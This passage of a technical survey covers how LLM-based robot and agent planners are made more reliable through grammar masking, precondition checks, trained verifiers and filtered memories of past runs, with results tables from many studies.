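In tests on open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format were the same, with gains of up to 17.4% when the constraint also ruled out impossible answers. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to prompts that asked for a different format. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that most open models became less accurate when asked for structured output, with or without masking, while recent closed models lost almost nothing. Letting a model reason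 or write a draft before it fills in the format recovers much of the loss. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), drafting first raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 15.24% to 39.0% on school math problems that required strict JSON.

The evidence on robot plans is less favorable. *ORDER* (2026) tested a small trained model that writes behavior trees, which specify what actions a robot tries and when. Enforcing the full grammar at every token produced plans that compiled but did the wrong thing. Forcing only the opening of the plan worked better.

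A model cannot write anything the enforced grammar leaves out, even if it needs to. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives the example of agents that call tools by writing special tags. If the software enforces a JSON grammar without those tags, the agents cannot call any tools.

For web services, a complete grammar may take little work to produce, because many services publish a machine-readable specification of the requests they accept. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns these specifications into constraints. The paper compares masking with retrieval of the same documentation on 395 tasks for four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The table shows the average change in the share of correct requests, relative to the same models with neither method.

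| Method | Model writes the whole request | Model receives the address |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | +113% | −3% |
| Masking | +209% | +143% |
| Both | +332% | +111% |

Masking eliminated illegal addresses and arguments. Retrieval reduced them but also led models to add optional arguments that the task didn't need. Using both gave the highest average for whole requests, but several models did worse with both than with neither.

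### Returning the broken precondition to the model

A precondition check, unlike a grammar of this kind, takes the state of the room into account, but someone must write the preconditions and a program must track the state. In November 2022, Raman, Cohen and colleagues told the model which preconditions its plan had broken so that it could correct the plan (*Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting*). They developed the method further in *CAPE* (2024).

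The method adds a check to Huang and colleagues' nearest-action matching. For the task "Organize pantry", the first three steps were to walk to the pantry, look at it and walk to the cereal. The model then wrote "put cereal on pantry", but the character's hands were empty. The software added the error "I am not holding cereal" to the prompt, followed by "A correct step would be to". The model continued with "grab cereal", which passed the check.

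Raman and colleagues tested messages with different amounts of detail on 100 VirtualHome tasks in seven homes. Five people rated every plan for a sample of half the tasks, but they saw each plan only up to the point where it could no longer run.

| Method | Judged correct | Executability |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-action matching | 38.15% | 72.52% |
| Trying the next-best actions | 38.89% | 76.43% |
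| SayCan with perfect success estimates | 28.89% | 100% |
| Message: the task failed | 41.11% | 97.57% |
| Message: the action that failed | 42.22% | 97.86% |
| Message: the action and the cause | 42.59% | 98.29% |
| The same, with examples and a new matching score | 49.63% | 96.29% |

Even an error message that didn't give the cause made nearly every plan executable. Naming the cause added only about 1.5 points of correctness, which could easily be chance. Two other changes raised correctness more. Showing the model three examples of corrected errors brought it to 47.04%, and multiplying similarity by the phrase's probability in the matching score, instead of adding them, brought it to 48.52%.

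SayCan's result shows the limits of knowing only which actions are possible. Raman and colleagues explain that the language model often gave low scores to actions that would have fixed a problem, so SayCan chose other feasible actions that didn't help. Their version of SayCan also considered at most 1,500 of VirtualHome's roughly 50,000 actions at each step.

Many errors remained after the extra messages. Only the version with causes and examples, but without the new score, resolved more errors (396) than it left unresolved (225). Most of the errors needed several corrective steps. A correction can also change what the plan achieves. In an example from the 2022 paper, a plan to put groceries in the fridge was corrected twice and ended up putting them on the pantry.

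On a real robot, with six tasks in two rooms, the full method scored 50% for correctness and SayCan scored 28.33%. The raters agreed only slightly about these plans.

### Testing goals before the robot acts

*Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) checks goals instead of steps. Its system, STARS, is part of a simulated robot that tidies rooms. For each object, the robot asks GPT-3 for a goal, such as "the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed". A separate planner then works out the actions.

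STARS requests several answers and checks whether the robot can parse each one, see every object it mentions, and do what its goal requires. For example, if an answer involves moving the dish rack, which the robot can't pick up, STARS sends back "No. Rack is not grabbable" and collects new answers. GPT-4 then picks the most reasonable answer from those that pass.

More than 70% of GPT-3's answers were unusable when the robot tidied a kitchen, and 85% were unusable in an office. The table shows the share of goals the robot achieved as Kirk and colleagues added each part.

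| Task | Prompt template only | Several answers | Checks and repairs added | GPT-4's choice added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen (35 objects) | 52.5% | 50.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Store groceries (15 objects) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Organize office (12 objects) | 35.7% | 21.4% | 64.3% | 92.9% |

Generating more answers didn't help until the software could reject the bad ones. GPT-4's choice also depended on the checks. When it chose from unchecked answers, the kitchen score fell from 50% to 40%, and the other two scores didn't change. In the kitchen, the full system used more than three times as many tokens as the template alone.

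The kitchen score stopped at 77.5% because the robot couldn't tell a clean mug from a dirty one. A mug could go in either the cupboard or the dishwasher, so a feasibility check accepted both. When Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, along with two similar facts, the score rose to 92.5%. When a person could reject goals and supply the right one, the robot completed every task. In the kitchen, the person used 127 words, compared with 403 without STARS.

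### Planning the missing steps

STARS and CAPE ask the language model to repair its own mistakes. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, give much of this work to a symbolic planner. Their system, SCLPlan, uses a PDDL domain written by an engineer, which may be incomplete. It works in a loop:

1. A language model translates the request into a PDDL goal.
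2. A symbolic planner searches for a complete plan. If it finds one, the robot carries it out.
3. If there is no plan, or an action fails, the language model proposes the next action.
4. The symbolic planner treats that action's preconditions as a small goal of its own. If they are already true, the robot acts. Otherwise the planner finds the steps that would make them true, and the robot takes those first.

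For example, if the model proposes "take the mug" while the microwave is closed, the planner adds "open the microwave" without querying the model again.

Byrd and colleagues tested SCLPlan on ALFWorld's 134 tasks and on 16 harder household tasks, such as "Rinse off the pan" for a robot that has no "clean" action.

| Method | ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | Harder tasks, GPT-4o-mini | Harder tasks, GPT-4o |
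|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 35.1% | 61.9% | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| With precondition checks | 81.3% | 97.0% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Full system | 99.3% | 98.5% | 62.5% | 93.8% |

The planner's complete plans supplied about 80% of the actions on ALFWorld, so the 99% result there is mostly evidence for the planner and the engineer's rules. On the harder tasks, complete plans supplied at most 6.4% of the actions, while the precondition checks added about a third. With GPT-4o-mini, the full system did worse on the harder tasks than the checks alone, but only by one task out of 16. In both simulations, the planner received the true state of the room.

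The team then ran ten tasks on a four-legged robot with an arm. SCLPlan completed all ten, the language model with precondition checks seven, the language model alone five, and the symbolic planner alone three. The symbolic planner could not handle a task in which a person would hand over a bag only after the robot brought a drink. Each method seems to have had one attempt per task, so these results are uncertain. With the checks, the language model failed three of the five tasks it had completed alone. This may be chance, or the checks may sometimes interfere.

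### Turning reasoning into tests that limit a search

Rules for a domain don't cover what a particular person wants from a plan. In *Constraints-of-Thought*, Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025) have a language model write rules for each request. The model breaks the person's strategy into pairs of an intention and a condition that a program can test. In the board game Risk, the intention "reinforce a border to deter enemy" might be paired with the condition "place 5 troops on Territory A".

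The conditions limit a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible plans and spends more time on promising branches. The language model proposes actions at the end of a branch. Before adding these to the tree, the software discards any that fail the current condition. A final check removes any remaining violations but doesn't replace them, so a plan may have gaps.

Alrashedy and colleagues tested plans for 1,053 written Risk strategies, measuring how far each plan's troop placements were from the ones that matched the strategy. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. With GPT-4.1, simply asking for a plan gave a distance of 0.60. Tree search without conditions was worse, at 0.76, and tree search with conditions was better, at 0.51. In a separate test on 100 examples, applying the conditions during the search instead of afterward reduced the distance from 0.86 to 0.75 and the time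 from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds.

The method also did slightly better than ordinary tree search at math problems and at writing code for 3D designs. But in those domains, language models judged whether an output met the conditions, so the tests were no longer exact.

A misread request produces a wrong condition, which the search then enforces. Alrashedy and colleagues deliberately changed the troop numbers in 10% to 30% of the conditions and found that results worsened gradually. They also describe conditions that were strict enough to remove good moves. The troop-number test doesn't cover conditions that name the wrong territory or reverse the strategy, and such errors might do more harm.

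### Checking every action before it runs

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller set of rules than a full planning domain. About 250 lines of Python keep track of where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and which objects are open or switched on. To pick something up, the robot must have found it and have an empty hand. To put something in a container, it must first open the container. The program steps through a plan, updates this record after each action, and stops at the first broken rule. A language model then rewrites only the rest of that part of the plan.

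The check takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan and doesn't call a language model. In 38 simulated household tasks with four language models, it blocked 206 actions with unmet preconditions. When Bui and colleagues added it to a planner that wrote its plan in one attempt, the share of steps the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. The gains for planners that already reasoned or divided up the task were smaller and could be due to chance.

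The complete SAGE system had 71% of its steps accepted, compared with 60% for the one-attempt planner, though SAGE's memory included plans for the tested tasks. Only 0.27% of SAGE's steps failed because of unmet preconditions, so most of its failures had other causes. Missing objects were probably one of them, because in a test with longer tasks, about half the steps in SAGE's plans named an object that wasn't in view.

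The check had little effect on whether plans achieved their goals. On Li and colleagues' VirtualHome tasks, the check raised executability by nearly 4 points for two small models and lowered it by 1.5 points for a larger one, while correctness stayed the same. In ALFWorld, every step the planners wrote could run, but they finished at most 4% of the tasks. Bui and colleagues had not adapted the planners' vocabulary to include cleaning, heating and cooling, which many ALFWorld tasks require.

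### Who writes the rules, and when they are wrong

A rule that is too loose allows bad steps, and one that is too strict always blocks certain good steps. Byrd and colleagues argue that an incomplete domain does no harm, because the language model takes over when the planner can't find a plan. That is reasonable when rules are missing, but a false precondition could send the robot on a detour or stop it from acting. The goal can also be wrong. If the language model leaves out "hot" when translating "put a hot mug on the table", the robot can deliver a cold mug and SCLPlan will mark the task as complete.

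Rules also depend on an accurate record of the room, since a rule about doors can't help if the camera system misses a closed door. Raman and colleagues used the simulator's checks, but Byrd and colleagues' robot had to build its record with cameras, after a person had listed the relevant kinds of objects and their properties.

Writing rules for each new domain takes work, although a published specification can remove most of it, as with web services. Newer models can also write the PDDL domain themselves. RPMS, a later system, combines rules with a memory of past runs. Bui and colleagues tried to infer preconditions from logs of each action, the state before it, and whether it succeeded. For example, if "take" always succeeds with an empty hand and fails with a full one, a program can infer that the hand must be empty.

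Without any hand-written rules, the program recovered 14 of 16 rules in the original simulated rooms and 13 of 16 in randomly generated houses. In ALFWorld, the inferred rules scored 0.89 on data the program had not used. The inferred rules blocked actions as well as the hand-written ones did, and deleting rules at random made the check worse only gradually.

This largely answers the objection that every new simulator needs an expert to write its preconditions. People still have to decide what the log records, because a program can't infer a rule about doors from a log that doesn't mention them. The log must also contain informative failures. If the robot only tried to take things from open containers, the program can't determine whether the door has to be open. Failures are easy to collect in a simulator, but on a real robot they can break things.

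Success in these logs means only that an action ran. Putting a metal fork in the microwave might count as a success, so a program that learns from such a log would not learn to forbid it. Someone still has to supply rules about harm and preference, as Kirk and colleagues had to tell GPT-4 which dishes were dirty.

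## Trained verifiers and the cost of a filter's mistakes, 2021 to 2026

The rules that Bui and colleagues inferred from logs cover only what must be true before an action can run. A trained verifier can also judge whether a step or plan is right for the request. The model learns from attempts labeled as successes or failures, so nobody has to write down what separates the two. SayCan learned its success estimate for picking things up in a similar way, but that estimate didn't depend on the request.

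A verifier can let a wrong plan through (a false acceptance) or block a right one (a false rejection). The harm these mistakes do depends on how often the planner is right before filtering.

### Learning from labeled attempts

An influential early version of the method solved school math problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, started with about 7,500 problems that had written solutions, and trained two copies of GPT-3:

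1. They trained the first copy, the generator, on the written solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made its attempts too similar to each other.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained the second copy, the verifier, to predict the probability that a given solution is right.

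For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the software returns the one with the highest verifier score, a method known as best-of-N. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger. When there were few training problems, though, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorized the answers.

With a 6-billion-parameter model, ranking more candidate solutions improved results up to 400 per problem, then made them worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a very large pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did better than the reverse, so the verifier may have relied on rough signs of quality instead of checking the working.

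*V-STaR* (2024) calculates best-of-N accuracy from one ranked list of candidates, because measuring it by drawing candidates repeatedly is slow and noisy. Suppose a verifier ranks four attempts, and from best to worst they are right, wrong, right and wrong. Two attempts can be drawn in six ways. The verifier picks the first attempt in all three pairs that include it, and the third only when it is paired with the fourth, so it picks a right attempt in four of the six pairs, or 67%. Choosing at random would give 50%.

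### Judging the result or each step

Labels based on the final answer count a solution as correct even if it reached that answer by faulty reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions line by line and found these false positives with every model and problem set tested. Generating more solutions did not make them less common, and GPT-4o was poor at spotting them.

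Verifiers can also be trained on labels for every step of a solution, rather than a single label for its outcome. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two approaches by having verifiers choose among 500 solutions to each math problem. Verifiers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels, whatever the amount of training data.

A verifier that reads a robot's whole plan can detect that the mug never gets heated, which no single step reveals. A verifier that judges each step can stop the robot before it makes a mistake, but its training labels are harder to get. A step such as "go to the fridge" might be a detour or the only way to find the milk, whereas a line of algebra is right or wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an agent's action is often not clearly right or wrong, so researchers have to estimate its correctness from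 how the run ends.

Judging every step also gives the verifier more chances to be wrong. If it rejects 5% of good steps, independently of each other, it will reject at least one step in about 40% of correct ten-step plans (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Outcome labels may be enough to teach a model to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model labels each step of an attempt and then the outcome, but training rewards it only for labeling the outcome correctly. Its step labels also improve, since a model that judges the steps correctly is more likely to judge the outcome correctly.

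A verifier can also check a step after it has run by comparing the result with the planner's prediction. *As Expected?* (2026) tested this with the language model Qwen3.6-Flash on 300 human-labeled comparisons. The model was right in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%), which required it to interpret changes in the state or arrangement of objects. This check can keep an error from spreading, but it can't prevent the first wrong action.

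### The share of accepted plans that are right

Suppose a share *p* of a planner's candidates is right, and a filter passes right candidates with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. The candidates that are right and get through make up a share *pt* of the total, and those that are wrong and get through make up (1 − *p*)*f*. Therefore

```
share of accepted plans that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)
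```

Suppose a filter passes every correct plan and a tenth of the wrong ones. If 20 of 100 plans are correct, it passes those 20 and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 71% of accepted plans are correct. If 60 are correct, it passes those 60 and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so 94% of accepted plans are correct. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, but users of the weaker planner would see a wrong plan almost five times as often.

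| Right before filtering (*p*) | Right plans passed (*t*) | Wrong plans passed (*f*) | Right after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 71% |
| 60% | 100% | 10% | 94% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 100% | 1% | 96% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

The third row shows that false rejections also lower the share, because fewer right plans remain relative to the wrong ones. In the last row, the filter passes right and wrong plans equally often, so it does no better than selecting plans at random.

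Generating more candidates doesn't change these percentages. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved a formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer when the software generates *N* candidates and picks at random among those the filter accepts:

```
P(right answer) = (pt / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]     where s = pt + (1 − p)f
```

*s* is the chance that the filter accepts any one candidate, and the part in square brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one of the *N*. In the first row of the table, *s* is 0.28, and the chance of a right answer rises from 20% with one candidate to 58% with five, 69% with ten and 71% with 20. It never goes above 71.4%, because extra candidates make it more likely that something passes but don't make an accepted plan more likely to be right. The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent.

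If there is only one candidate, a filter can't raise the success rate and will lower it whenever it rejects a correct answer. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of a set of software issues in one attempt. Adding a language model that rejected doubtful fixes lowered this to 25.1%, so the model rejected about 23% of the correct fixes. That loss may be acceptable where a wrong action is much worse than no action.

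### Repeated attempts at coding problems

Programming exercises are convenient for studying this limit because some come with both a small set of tests and a much more thorough one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the small sets from two collections of exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, as an imperfect filter and the thorough sets to decide which programs were correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval exercise and 50 for each MBPP exercise. The researchers left out exercises where programs that passed the thorough set failed the small one, so in effect *t* was 1.

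Among the programs that passed the small test set, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to whole numbers. It passed because the small test set contained only whole numbers. For some weak models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts would have let these models match GPT-4o.

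Stroebl and colleagues then worked out when a system should give up. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up earned nothing. They didn't count computing time. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and with a penalty of 4 points it was at most five for all four models they examined. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. These limits depend on the penalty, since extra attempts can't lower the score without one.

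Later attempts are riskier because exercises differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B with a simple model in which 58% of exercises are easy and the rest are hard. An attempt is right 87% of the time on an easy exercise and 13% on a hard one, and a quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. Those figures give the following chances if every earlier attempt failed the tests:

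| Attempt | Chance that the exercise is hard | Chance that a program that passes is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong program loses as many points as a right one gains, the third attempt lowers the score on average. Robot plans probably follow the same pattern, so a plan that passes after several rejections deserves more suspicion than one that passes immediately.

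The pattern was weaker for the Code Llama and Command model families. Their share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Better checkers and second opinions

The limit would not apply to a checker with no false acceptances (*f* = 0). Every answer it accepted would be right, even if the planner rarely succeeded, and more attempts would keep helping. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of software that checks mathematical proofs. Exact rule checks can also avoid false acceptances when checking a plan, provided that the rules and the goal are complete and correct.

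Otherwise, the options are a better planner or a better verifier. Changing the planner can also change *f*, because stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to detect. Iyengar found that HumanEval's small test sets passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have more wrong programs among those accepted. If 10% of the weak model's programs and 90% of the strong model's programs are right, the formula gives 88% right among the weak model's accepted programs and 97% among the strong model's. A developer who changes the planner should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again.

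Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that when eight language models judged answers to competition math problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts from these judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and success hardly changed. On difficult science questions, the same change cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of candidates.

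### Choosing a household robot's next action

Recordings of robot failures are scarce because most datasets contain only successful demonstrations. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3, a language model, about 11,000 successful runs from two household simulators and asked it to write a failed version of each. In one, the robot tries to pick up a tennis racket before finding it. The same model then judged every action and gave a short explanation. The researchers used an equal number of right and wrong actions to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text. The labels are therefore o3's own judgments, whereas Cobbe and colleagues could check each answer against a known one.

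The method, called VEGAS, trains another copy of the small model to act as the planner. Before each step, the planner proposes 16 actions with reasons. The verifier judges each one five times, and the robot takes the action with the most favorable verdicts.

They tested it in rooms the models had not seen, with requests that differed from those in training. LangR has 800 such requests and EB-ALFRED has 300. The untrained verifier in the table is the same small model without training on o3's examples.

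| Test | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR, all tasks | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Moving three objects (training had at most two) | 64% | 65% | 82% |
| Finding every object of one kind | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| EB-ALFRED, all tasks | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| Long tasks | 22% | 24% | 34% |
| Objects described by appearance (EB-ALFRED) | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The untrained verifier chose among the same number of proposals, so the overall gains came from the training, not from having more options. The trained verifier worked well on most unfamiliar requests, but on EB-ALFRED it made results worse when a request described an object by its color or shape. On LangR requests that describe objects instead of naming them, it raised success from 59% to 62%. Results were similar overall with a second small model, Gemma-3-4B.

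The verifier also helped planners it had not been trained with. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model, from 30% to 38% on EB-ALFRED. The rooms and actions still came from the simulator behind the verifier's training data, so this result doesn't show whether it would help in new kinds of homes.

Singhi and colleagues measured task completion, which doesn't show how often the verifier rejects good actions. A false rejection does limited harm in this design because the robot always takes the best-scoring action, and another good proposal may score highest. When o3 graded the proposals, at least one of ten was right 89% of the time. The method needs 96 model calls per step, but running them in parallel kept the delay to 8 seconds, compared with 3 for a single proposal.

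Larger models can be useful verifiers without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of attempts at command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench V2 test. When the model wrote a single score for each attempt, 27% of comparisons ended in a tie, so the researchers averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. This helped the verifier prefer the successful attempt in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%.

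The full method reached 86.5% success on the test. Together, the systems on the public leaderboard solved 98.9% of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Some of the gap comes from the verifier choosing badly, but the leaderboard also has a much larger pool of attempts.

### Judging and revising household records

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, used a verifier that needed no training. They prompted a language model to flag unnecessary or contradictory actions in a plan and name any missing ones. A second model revised the plan, and the two repeated this for up to five rounds.

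The plans came from TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out in a simulator by remote control. The records contain mistakes such as picking up a television remote while cooking. The researchers labeled 1,408 actions from 100 records by hand and compared the judge's flags with their labels. Recall is the share of errors that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of those flags that were right.

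| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, with revisions | Precision, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |

The ranges cover four revising models. The paper's abstract lists up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but no judge achieved both. The judge with 90% recall had 80% precision, and DeepSeek-R1 had 100% precision but missed about a third of the errors. A simple program with fixed rules found only 22% of the errors.

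Hariharan and colleagues did not report the share of good steps that the judge leaves alone, which is different from precision. If one action in five was wrong, o4-mini would have flagged roughly 1.5% of the good actions on a single pass, and Llama 4 Scout roughly 3%. Some of these mistakes came from losing track of objects. In a record of someone setting a table, the judge flagged the second plate as a repetition of the first.

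After three rounds, the judges flagged no further problems in 96.5% of the plans. This figure measures agreement between the two models. It doesn't show that the plans would work, because the judges read only text and nobody ran the revised plans. The records covered 15 common household goals, so they provide no evidence about unfamiliar kinds of tasks. People made the errors in these records, and a language model planner may make different ones.

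### Predicting the result on a robot arm

A verifier can judge a plan's predicted result instead of its wording. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) does this for a small robot arm that moves colored blocks. GPT-4o proposes three plans from a camera image. A second model predicts how the scene would change after each step, and the verifier estimates whether the final scene would meet the goal. Eze and Crick trained both the predictor and the verifier in a simulated copy of the workspace, where block positions determine the labels.

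The full system completed 50 of 60 attempts, compared with 32 for GPT-4o alone. Catching bad plans accounted for only 4 of the 18 extra successes, because GPT-4o's plans were already correct in 56 attempts and the verifier raised this to 60. The other 14 came from fewer slips in grasping and placing blocks, even though both systems used the same movement skills. Chance may explain some of this, or the verifier may have favored plans that were easier to carry out.

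The verifier's accuracy depended on the predictor's. When Eze and Crick replaced their predictor with an earlier one, the verifier approved no plan within the allowed attempts in 38% of cases, and the robot carried out an unapproved plan instead. Unapproved plans succeeded 67% of the time and approved plans 59%, so approval was almost useless for predicting whether a plan would work.

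## Reusing records of successful runs, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have built many agents that learn from records of their own runs. Whether this helps depends on which runs the software stores and how well an old record fits the new task. A wrong plan that a verifier accepts usually fails once, but if the system stores it as an example, the mistake can recur each time a similar request arrives.

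The method works in a cycle:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the software saves the trajectory.
2. A judge decides whether the run succeeded. The judge can be a program, a person or a language model.
3. If the run succeeded, the software stores the trajectory, or something shorter derived from it.
4. When a similar task arrives, the software retrieves the closest records and adds them to the prompt.

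The last step is ordinary retrieval of worked examples, except that the agent produced the examples itself. For instance, a run where the robot heated a mug and put it on the coffee table could serve as the example for the task "put a hot potato on the counter".

### What the early systems stored

The agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored programs that GPT-4 wrote to complete tasks in the game Minecraft, such as crafting a stone shovel. The software ran each program and returned any errors, and a second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the software added the program to a skill library, indexed by the embedding of a short description. For each new task, the software retrieved the five most relevant programs, and new programs could build on them.

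The library made little difference when the agent was learning to craft simple tools. On four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, however, the agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 26 to 36 without it, though each average covers at most three attempts. Without GPT-4's judgments, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of items. Some of those judgments were wrong. GPT-4 did not always recognize, for example, that having spider string meant the agent had beaten a spider. A false rejection keeps a working program out of the library.

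*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) stored whole successful trajectories along with general tips. The agent retried training tasks that it had failed, and GPT-4 compared the failed and successful runs to write the tips. One tip was to consider an item's typical use when searching for it. GPT-4 could also edit tips and vote them up or down, and the software deleted any tip whose score fell to zero.

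On ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 40% of tasks without this memory, 55% with successful runs from similar tasks in the prompt, and 59% with those runs and tips. When the software chose the runs at random, success was only 42.5%, so the benefit depended on finding similar tasks.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) stores shorter routines. A language model reads past runs, extracts sequences of steps that several tasks share, and writes a description of each. It can do this in advance from training examples or while working through new tasks. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes the method for learning only from successful runs, which prevents it from storing warnings about what failed.

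In all three systems, a language model still decides what to do with the retrieved material. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) instead turns successful runs into a workflow that ordinary software executes. The software calls a language model only at the steps that need one.

### Agents repeat what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how a growing memory affects an agent. They used three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path in 2,000 driving scenes, and one identified attacks in 1,200 samples of network traffic. The agents started with 100 or 180 stored examples and retrieved one to four for each task.

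The more a new task resembled the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output tended to resemble the recorded output. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property. It helps when the record is right, but the agent is likely to repeat any error in the record. If the software then stores the new result, the error can spread to later tasks.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time after retrieving a correct record and 20% of the time after retrieving a wrong one. If every record is correct at first, 80% of the new runs succeed. If the software stores all of these runs and the agent retrieves only from them, the success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. It then falls to about 61% and eventually settles at 50%. If the software stored only the runs that a perfect judge accepted, the rate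 would stay at 80%. If the judge accepted every correct run and half of the wrong ones, the rate would settle at about 69%.

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for storing runs. The first kept the memory fixed, and the second stored every run. The third, loose selection, used a language model to judge each run, except that for the hospital questions the judgment was the agent's own signal that it had finished. The fourth, strict selection, used software to compare each result with the known answer, simulating a careful human judge. The table shows the success rate over the whole series of tasks, with the final number of records in brackets.

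| Storage rule | Hospital questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Loose selection | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict selection | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

The first two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they did not learn at all. Strict selection was best for all three, and its success rate on the driving task kept rising as the memory grew. The differences on network attacks are small, and the first three rows of that column could easily differ by chance.

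Loose selection gave mixed results. In the driving test, it did worse than the fixed memory, which contained only correct paths. On the hospital questions, it nearly doubled the success rate. The loose judge added about 1,780 records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the new records must have contained wrong answers. A large memory with many errors can evidently be more useful than 100 examples, perhaps because it is more likely to contain a close match.

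To measure how much the errors hurt performance, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test, replacing the agent's own output in every retrieved record with the correct path. With loose or no selection, the agent using its own records fell further and further behind this error-free version. With strict selection, it started behind but gradually caught up. In another test, they added random errors to the initial driving examples, and performance fell sharply within 500 tasks even though the memory was fixed.

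Strict selection is hard to reproduce in practice because it requires the right answers, which the agent is trying to predict. A household robot would instead depend on a person's feedback or a check of the room's final state. Because agents tend to copy records, an attacker also has a reason to plant false ones.

### Deleting records and ranking them by results

Xiong and colleagues also tested three ways to delete records. One removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. Another removed those it had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. The third combined these rules. According to the paper's formula, the combined rule deletes only records that meet both conditions, which should leave more records than either rule alone. It usually left fewer, so the software probably deleted records that met either condition.

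| Deletion rule | Hospital, loose judge | Driving, loose judge | Network, loose judge | Hospital, strict judge | Driving, strict judge | Network, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.35% | 37.04% | 60.67% | 38.89% | 50.94% | 63.33% |
| Rarely retrieved | 30.30% | 36.39% | 59.58% | 39.04% | 50.94% | 61.83% |
| Poor results | 32.04% | 34.02% | 53.08% | 42.65% | 51.81% | 67.67% |
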